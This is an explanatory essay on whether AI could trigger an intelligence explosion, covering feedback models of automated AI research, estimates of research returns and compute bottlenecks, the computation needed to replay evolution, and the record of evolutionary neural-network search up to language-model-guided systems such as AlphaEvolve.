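With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the process starts to accelerate when s passes 0.83. With β at 0.8, it never accelerates, even if the AI is just as intelligent and does everything.

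Crossing the tipping point need not have dramatic effects. If each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, and the first takes a year, growth takes more than 13 years to become ten times as fast. By then the technology would have improved ten-billion-fold, though it might well reach a physical limit first.

Feedback also matters below the tipping point. The ratio sλ/β corresponds to Yudkowsky's k. When k is below 1, feedback can't sustain growth by itself, but it amplifies growth from outside sources, such as hiring more people. If outside input grows steadily, the long-run growth rate is 1/(1 − k) times what it would be without feedback. A k of 0.5 doubles the rate, and a k of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. AI could therefore speed up progress a great deal while still depending on people to keep adding resources.

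### What the published estimates imply

When AI does all the research, s is 1 and k is λ/β. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort and write it as r. Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI. The central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide. Two of the three include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

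Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. They don't account for limits on computing power or data.

The illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β give an r of 1.2, which is at the bottom of the published range, yet they produce a far slower acceleration. This is because the ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between them determines how much each doubling shortens the next. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. The forecast of a very rapid explosion therefore depends on λ as well as r. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the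 tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of 17 months.

The estimates of r are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which may miss contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some gains that look like better algorithms may have come from larger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could make the true r higher. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

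Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, nevertheless argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. These judgements are based on models that rely on the same sparse data.

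### Why the feedback does not yet sustain itself

Those forecasts concern full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, most of them academic economists, examines how strong the feedback is now. Their model adds a step to the simple equation. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

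That requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1.

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many AI tests. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
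3. The response of research to capability is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity. This is the quantity they know least about.

They therefore work backwards to find how much research productivity would have to rise with capability. With a return of 1, research effort must triple whenever efficiency triples. Tripling efficiency adds only about 7 points, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

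They test this by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is a little under 0.6. For k to reach 1, research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

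Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. In METR's *Notes*, a series from an organisation that tests AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that the true gain for individual Anthropic researchers is plausibly more than twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point. The fourfold estimate also comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16-point interval exactly.

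The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain than the 9 per cent figure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other numbers hold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. In a note on the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose".

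There is better evidence that the feedback is strengthening than there is for any single estimate of its strength. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of little use for research. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise, because the latest points may be worth more than the first. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably getting closer to it, though their judgement is not independent because they cite the same calibration.

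### The work that cannot speed up

The simple equation treats s as fixed, but s can fall as AI improves, because work that AI can't speed up takes a growing share of the time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the tasks that take 80 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it can run at most five times as fast.

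This limit also weakens the feedback. At first, the AI's tasks take up 80 per cent of the time, so making the AI 1 per cent faster speeds up the project by about 0.8 per cent. Once the project is down to 28 days, the AI's tasks take up 8 of them, and a further 1 per cent gain speeds up the project by about 0.29 per cent. In the simple equation, s has fallen from 0.8 to 0.29. A process that had passed its tipping point could therefore fall back below it, even though the AI was still improving.

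Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing software run faster. Some of those gains have small upper limits. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed.

The 20 days of other work could shrink, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both making AI cheaper to run and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share halved with each doubling of the technology, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to ten, then twenty. Acceleration could continue as long as AI took over new tasks quickly enough. Nobody has good data on how fast the share is shrinking, or on which tasks will remain.

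Some delays come from training time rather than from people. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which allows at most four full runs a year if they are done one after another. Developers can improve a model between runs and find ways to train it faster, but Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much this would reduce the delay.

### Whether computing power is such a limit

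AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Research labour might soon be plentiful by comparison. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, if expert-level AI systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It is unclear how much so many researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, especially since chips running the AI systems can't run experiments at the same time.

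The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and fixed compute limits the pace of progress however much labour there is. If labour and compute have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as a project in which half the work can't be sped up, so progress can't exceed twice today's pace.

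| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace with fixed compute and unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

These figures follow Tom Davidson's calculations in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was answering Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had a similar elasticity, its pace could never rise more than about sixfold without more compute, and Epoch AI argued that an explosion driven by software alone would soon stall.

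Davidson doubts that evidence from factories applies to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter, and smarter researchers can choose better experiments. He thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, and that the elasticity for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. Compute would then matter little early in an explosion and a great deal later. He put the chance at 10 to 40 per cent that effective training compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year without extra hardware.

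A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, raised another problem with the formula by imagining a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as an ordinary employee. People in that world could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligences would barely improve on Bob's pace. That conclusion seems absurd, so the formula's conclusion about our world may be mistaken too. The ceiling depends on how scarce compute already is compared with labour, which is an assumption in the formula. Davidson accepted the criticism in the same discussion, but thought it was weaker if the scarce input is large experiments instead of compute in general.

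When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. But it will also use the better algorithms in its largest models, so the number of experiments it can run at close to full scale stays the same. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether smaller experiments are informative. If they are not, better algorithms do not relieve the shortage of useful experiments.

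Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how far the companies shifted from people to compute as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute. When they counted experiments at close to full scale, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

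When the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as AI improves. They find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate based on such experiments could be badly wrong.

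The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible full-scale experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that small experiments are useful. However, the number of researchers grew over the same period, and some of the progress may have come from the growth in training compute itself. Small experiments can also mislead researchers. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of training compute than at low ones.

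The 2026 papers leave the question open. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed, while Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of compute among the best arguments against acceleration. Both papers have co-authors who took part in the earlier dispute, Davidson on one and Whitfill and Wu on the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but they note that it would be expensive.

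### A tipping point for the whole research process

This view still allows for a tipping point, but as a property of the research process, not of the machine. Suppose two laboratories use the same AI, and λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 in both. The first, where people check only the final results, has an s of 0.9 and a k of 1.08, so its research accelerates. The second, where people approve every experiment, has an s of 0.7 and a k of 0.84, so its research does not.

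Intelligence still matters, because a more capable AI can take over more of the work and may choose better experiments. If only one task still requires people, a small gain in ability could raise s suddenly, and the result would look much like Good's threshold. But the same change could come from cheaper chips, quicker approval or a better way to learn from small experiments, with no change in the AI's intelligence. A brilliant AI might also fail to trigger acceleration if it cost more to run than the people it replaced.

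The abilities that drive acceleration may be narrow. An AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms and pass the tipping point without becoming much better at work whose results are slow or hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one.

More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to make the next AI more capable. In the full model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up. In an invented example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 falls short of 1, but two economic loops with strengths of 0.25 and 0.2 bring the total to 1.05. The economic loops are slower because companies have to build factories and power stations. Like the late neutrons in the Chicago pile, they could make growth self-sustaining but slow enough for people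 to respond.

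## How much computation it would take to evolve a mind

De Garis and Chalmers both took human evolution as proof that an unguided search can find intelligence. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that anyone could repeat the search, which went on for hundreds of millions of years in an enormous number of animals. Several researchers have tried to settle the matter by estimating how many operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) a computer would need to simulate the nervous systems of all those animals.

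### Counting worms and counting neurons

The best-known estimate, a median of about 10⁴¹ operations, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she used evolution as one of six biological benchmarks to estimate how much computation the training would take. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which multiplies three numbers.

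- Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
- Most animals in that time were tiny. Cotra takes a nematode worm as typical and assumes that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment.
- Each worm's nervous system performs the equivalent of about 10,000 operations a second.

All three estimates are rough. The nematode population alone could be from 10²⁰ to 10²². In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". The final forecast gives the evolution yardstick a weight of only 10 per cent.

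Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had based their estimate on neurons rather than worms. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations a second, and models that treat groups of neurons together take 100 to 1,000 times fewer. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes up to 10,000 times that.

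Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would need to be to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Their estimate is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, although their own inputs put the low end nearer 10³⁴. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range implies a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure falls near the bottom of this range, but the agreement is not very reassuring, because a range spanning 13 factors of ten would contain almost any estimate.

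### How far away current training runs are

The largest training run with a published estimate, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years. It would take about 24 years at fourfold growth and 18 at sixfold, the ends of Epoch AI's range.

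That date is unreliable. Training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved, because companies have bought far more chips and used them for longer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. If that were the only source of growth, closing the gap would take about 96 years. According to the blog post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Cotra estimated that 10²⁴ operations cost about $10 million in 2019. At that price, 10⁴¹ operations would cost 10²⁴ dollars, or about ten billion years of the world's economic output. Prices would have to fall very far before any amount of spending could cover the rest.

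The figure for Grok 4 is also old. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question from September 2025, gave it as the largest run to date, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ by then. Either growth has slowed or companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to make an estimate. Even the estimates we have are often guesses. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. But an error of that size hardly affects the comparison, and matters far less than the uncertainty about evolution, because a training run ten times larger than Grok 4's would bring the date forward by less than a year and a half.

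### Why the true cost could be lower

Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and that in a very dangerous environment it may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of evolution involved traits unrelated to intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites evolved in response to each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have killed their carriers every time.

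Engineers could avoid much of this waste. They can run computers on electricity, so they don't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. They can choose tests that reward reasoning, arrange them in order of difficulty, and step in when a population gets stuck on a mediocre design. They may not have to simulate an animal's whole life to find out how well it reasons.

Shulman and Bostrom had no way to measure the total saving and suggested that it might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. A factor of 10⁵ would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶ operations, which is still far out of reach. A factor of 10¹⁰ would reduce it to 10³¹, which training runs could reach in about six years at fivefold annual growth. A factor of 10²⁵ would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could perform in one second, so if a saving that large were easy to obtain, somebody would probably have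 evolved a mind by now.

All these reductions in computation depend on the engineers knowing which tests to use. De Garis never found a test for general intelligence, and a badly chosen test could waste more computation than natural selection did.

### Why it could be higher

Cotra's calculation covers neurons but not the environment they respond to. Sempere objects that evolution needs a simulated world, just as a program learning to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. He mentions the video game Minecraft, whose world of simple blocks takes about 500 billion operations a second. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and that running hardware used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10²⁹. Both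 amounts are negligible compared with Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹.

But those figures are for running a single computer system, and Cotra's calculation has 10²¹ animals alive at once. Their nervous systems together perform 10²⁵ operations a second, as many as 20 trillion copies of Minecraft would perform. Each copy would have to hold at least 50 million animals for the worlds to take no more computation than the brains. If each held 1,000, the worlds would take 50,000 times as much computation as the brains, and the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁵ operations.

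Simulating the world in more detail would take even more computation. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations by a blogger called Meandering Moose, who allowed one operation a second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low for a true simulation of atoms, because atoms affect one another.

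Ege Erdil tried to put an upper limit on the total using the energy that reaches the Earth. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, so a year's energy allows only a limited number of operations. After allowing for the inefficiency of real systems, Erdil got 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy that a human body uses per operation and got 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. They concede that simulating a natural process may take more energy than the process itself, so a limit on how much computation evolution did may not limit how much it would take to simulate evolution.

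| What the estimate covers | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 30 | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Nervous systems, counted as worms | 10⁴¹ |
| Nervous systems, counted as neurons | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Earth's energy, at Erdil's assumed efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ or more |

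Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving a mind requires a realistic world. An artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight at least as much. Simulating atoms does seem unnecessary, since few animals ever needed to notice them. It is less obvious that a simulation could omit the world's physical and social variety, because narrow tests tend to produce specialists. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to evolve in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important steps in evolution might then take millions of years.

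### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates assume that simulating one Earth would be enough to evolve intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, a simulation would have to cover about a million planets to expect one success, raising an estimate of 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷.

We can't rule out that intelligence evolved here by rare luck just by observing that it did evolve. Every species that asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on most planets with life or, in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This observer-selection objection threatens any argument that infers from human evolution that intelligence is easy to find, including arguments that don't involve copying evolution's method.

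The seriousness of the objection depends on an unresolved question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as though you were a random member of the group that exists. Being in the first ten rooms was certain on heads and had a 1 per cent chance on tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. The two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

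Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would be more observers like us if it did. Many people find this too good to be true. The same reasoning would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that idea some chance beforehand. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, and the case for easy evolution has to rest on details of the fossil record and the living world.

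### What crows and octopuses add

The most useful of these details is that considerable intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

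Observers will always find at least one intelligent lineage on their planet, their own, but this selection effect can't explain why other animals, such as octopuses, are also clever. If the step from a worm's nervous system to tool use required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for several lineages to have taken it.

The evidence still has gaps. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret it: human-level intelligence may evolve easily, the step from crows or chimpanzees to people may be the hard one, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually promising type of brain. All the clever animals inherited their nervous systems from that ancestor, so their success can't show how hard it was to evolve neurons. An octopus brain might also be a dead end, as a chess program is for building a general intelligence. No other lineage has reached the human level, perhaps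 because it is hard, or because the first species to get there takes over the planet before a second can follow.

The timing of our appearance is also strong evidence that evolution didn't need a long series of very improbable steps. A step is "hard" if it would typically take longer than the Earth's whole habitable period. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. People appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share that would have it this early is about 0.8ⁿ. For seven hard steps, that is 21 per cent, which is unremarkable. For 100, it is about one in five billion.

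But this limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick several locks and we hear only from those who succeed. A lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both appear to have taken about 15 minutes. A single step as hard as the million-year lock, perhaps the origin of neurons, would make a replay of evolution hopeless. Engineers might still avoid that step, since they already know how to build artificial neurons.

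### Whether 10⁴¹ operations is an upper bound

Ahuja and Schmidt call Cotra's figure a "soft upper bound" because they expect human methods to be at least as efficient as natural selection. The best evidence for this is models trained by gradient descent, which have learned to write working programs and prove theorems with about 10²⁶ operations. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an animal that could do these things. 10⁴¹ looks far too high as an estimate of the computation people need to build a highly capable machine by any method.

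Models such as Grok 4 learned from human writing, which records the results of centuries of thinking. By Cotra's figures, the brains of everyone alive perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so they match the computation used to train Grok 4 in little more than a minute. Evolution did not have this writing, and a search that started from nothing would also have to do without it.

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is not a safe upper bound for that kind of search, which is the kind in de Garis's original argument. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment and assumes that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky. An engineer's shortcuts might save more computation than these two factors would add, but nobody has shown that they would. A search that starts from a trained model or a human design has a large head start, and Cotra's figure has little bearing on it.

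Sempere suggests working out the simplest world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, and then how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first half and made little progress, so experiments look more promising than calculation. Researchers could evolve agents from scratch, without human data, in worlds of increasing detail, and record how much computation the agents need to match a worm, a bee and eventually a crow on the same tests of learning and memory. If more detailed worlds made no difference, the objection about environments would be much weaker. Repeating each run from different random starting points would show how much depended on luck. Only a run that reached human ability would establish an upper bound, but a steep rise in computation between the worm and the bee would be strong evidence that the sceptics are right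 about this method.

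## What evolutionary search has produced in neural networks

Researchers have been evolving neural networks for more than thirty years. A few of these networks have beaten the best human designs of the time, but nobody has evolved a mind from nothing. As far as outsiders can tell, today's leading models contain few products of evolutionary search, which suggests that it has not been a main source of progress in AI. People designed the transformer and most of its later refinements, and gradient descent finds the weights. Evolutionary search has mostly made the code and chips behind the models slightly more efficient.

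### How NEAT grows a network

Most early evolved networks were small, and many of them controlled robots. In *A.I. 101*, Floreano, Mondada and colleagues describe a wheeled robot 6 centimetres across that evolved for a week in the 1990s. It was scored on moving while keeping away from obstacles. Its simulated battery lasted 20 seconds, but driving over a black patch on the floor recharged it. Charging did not count towards the score, yet after 240 generations one robot was returning to the patch about two seconds before its battery ran out. So a simple evaluator can favour behaviour that nobody specified, if the environment makes it useful. But when the team evolved predator and prey robots against each other, both eventually returned to earlier strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

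Before 2002, a person usually fixed the architecture of an evolved neural network. That year, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that evolves the architecture and the weights together. It starts with the smallest possible networks, whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or insert a new unit into an existing connection.

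Suppose unit A connects to unit B with a weight of 0.8. To insert unit C, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones, from A to C with a weight of 1 and from C to B with a weight of 0.8. The network then behaves much as it did before, and later mutations can make C useful.

NEAT numbers every new connection so that it can match the corresponding parts of two differently shaped networks before crossing them. It also groups similar networks and makes them compete mainly within their group, because a new unit often lowers a network's score at first and would otherwise disappear before evolution could tune it. NEAT needed about 33,000 trials to learn a standard task, balancing two poles on a moving cart without information about their speeds. The best earlier evolutionary method in the comparison needed about 169,000.

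NEAT's networks had only a handful of units, and building a modern network one unit at a time would take far too long.

### Google's evolved image classifiers

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved neural networks using mutations that could insert or remove a whole layer. The networks had to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. Every network in the first generation had a single layer and performed very badly.

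At each step, a computer picked two networks at random from a population of 1,000 and deleted the less accurate one. It copied the other, applied one of eleven kinds of mutation, trained the copy by backpropagation and tested it on 5,000 pictures not used in training. The copy kept all of its parent's weights that still fitted after the mutation. Without this inheritance, accuracy reached only 92.2 per cent.

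The best network from five runs classified 94.6 per cent of the test pictures correctly. ResNet, a well-known human design from the year before, scored 93.4 per cent, and the best human design scored 96.7 per cent. Some of the evolved networks contained obviously redundant parts, such as consecutive layers mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

Real and a partly different team did better in 2019 by searching a smaller space. People fixed the network's overall layout, and evolution designed two small building blocks that were repeated throughout it. At each step the program removed the oldest network instead of the worst, so a design that had scored well through luck could not survive for long. The resulting network, AmoebaNet, reached 83.9 per cent on ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories. The best human design in their comparison scored 82.7 per cent but used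 only about a third as many weights.

### The Evolved Transformer and AutoML-Zero

The Evolved Transformer, by David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le (2019), started its search from a human design, the transformer, which was then two years old. The transformer went into the first generation, and evolution altered it from there. Each candidate was scored on how well it predicted German translations of English sentences. Training every candidate fully would have taken too much compute, so the program trained each one briefly and continued training only the most promising.

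The Evolved Transformer matched the original large transformer with 37.6 per cent fewer weights but did not replace it. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, including this one, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

AutoML-Zero (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closest to de Garis's hope of evolving something from very little. It evolved the whole learning algorithm, including the rule that changes the weights. Candidates started as empty programs and grew into short ones made of basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. Evolution found linear models first, then a small neural network trained by gradient descent, which nobody had put into the search. It later found refinements that people already knew, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging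 the weights.

| Search | What evolution could change | Evaluator | Computation | Result against human designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2017 | Almost any arrangement of standard image-processing layers | Accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures | 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a run | 2.1 points behind the best |
| AmoebaNet, 2019 | Two small blocks in a fixed layout | The same, after short training | 450 graphics chips for 7 days | 1.2 points ahead, with a larger network |
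| Evolved Transformer, 2019 | Layers within a transformer-like frame | Prediction of translations | Roughly 200 of Google's chips for a week | Equal quality with 37.6% fewer weights |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | Whole learning programs | Accuracy at telling apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories | Thousands of candidates a second on each processor core | 84.1% against 82.2% for a simple two-layer network |

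Experiments that gave evolution more freedom compared its results with weaker human designs. AutoML-Zero had the widest search space, and its best algorithm beat only a very simple network.

### Why random search came close

Narrow search spaces made the successes hard to interpret. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS, a leading gradient-based architecture search method. On a language task, random search scored 55.5 and DARTS scored 55.7, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85 per cent, compared with 2.76 per cent for DARTS. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues (2020) found that several leading methods did no better, on average, than choosing architectures at random from the same space.

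A random search of 60 designs has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding one in the best 5 per cent of a search space, because the chance that all 60 miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If people have built the space from parts that already work well, a design in the best 5 per cent may be almost as good as the best one, leaving very little to gain from a more sophisticated search.

These studies mostly tested methods other than evolution, but AmoebaNet used the same type of search space. Much of its accuracy therefore came from the people who designed the layout and chose the parts.

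Selection matters more in a wide search space. When Real and colleagues turned off selection in their 2017 experiment, accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of selection, because the random run had the same hardware for the same time but produced many tiny networks that trained almost instantly. It performed only 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 450 times fewer than a normal run. In AutoML-Zero, random search was unlikely to find the more complex algorithms, because almost every random program is useless.

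Evolution therefore produced its best networks in the search spaces where it had the least to add. For de Garis's claim to hold, evolutionary search must do well in a wide space, where people haven't already made most of the design choices.

### How a language model changes the search

Since 2025, most prominent projects have used language models to propose mutations. Traditional mutations are random changes, limited to types that people chose in advance. A language model can rewrite any part of a program, and it has learned from large amounts of human code and research which changes are likely to help.

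The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on the company's Gemini models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its loop in *AlphaEvolve*.

1. A person writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores, and a starting program with marks around the parts that may change.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others that scored well.
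3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.
5. The system applies the edits and runs the new program on easy tests, then on harder ones if it does well.
6. The database stores the program and its scores. It is designed to keep a variety of good programs, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

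In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent is an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model suggests that a larger network could learn more complex features, adds three more blocks, and switches to a better rule for updating the weights. A traditional mutation might add a block, but it would not add three and adjust the training to suit them.

This makes the search far more efficient. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller language models, needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Turing expected that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would do better than blind evolution, and the language model now plays part of that role. But the language model learned from human writing through gradient descent, so the success of this method is not evidence that evolution can work without either.

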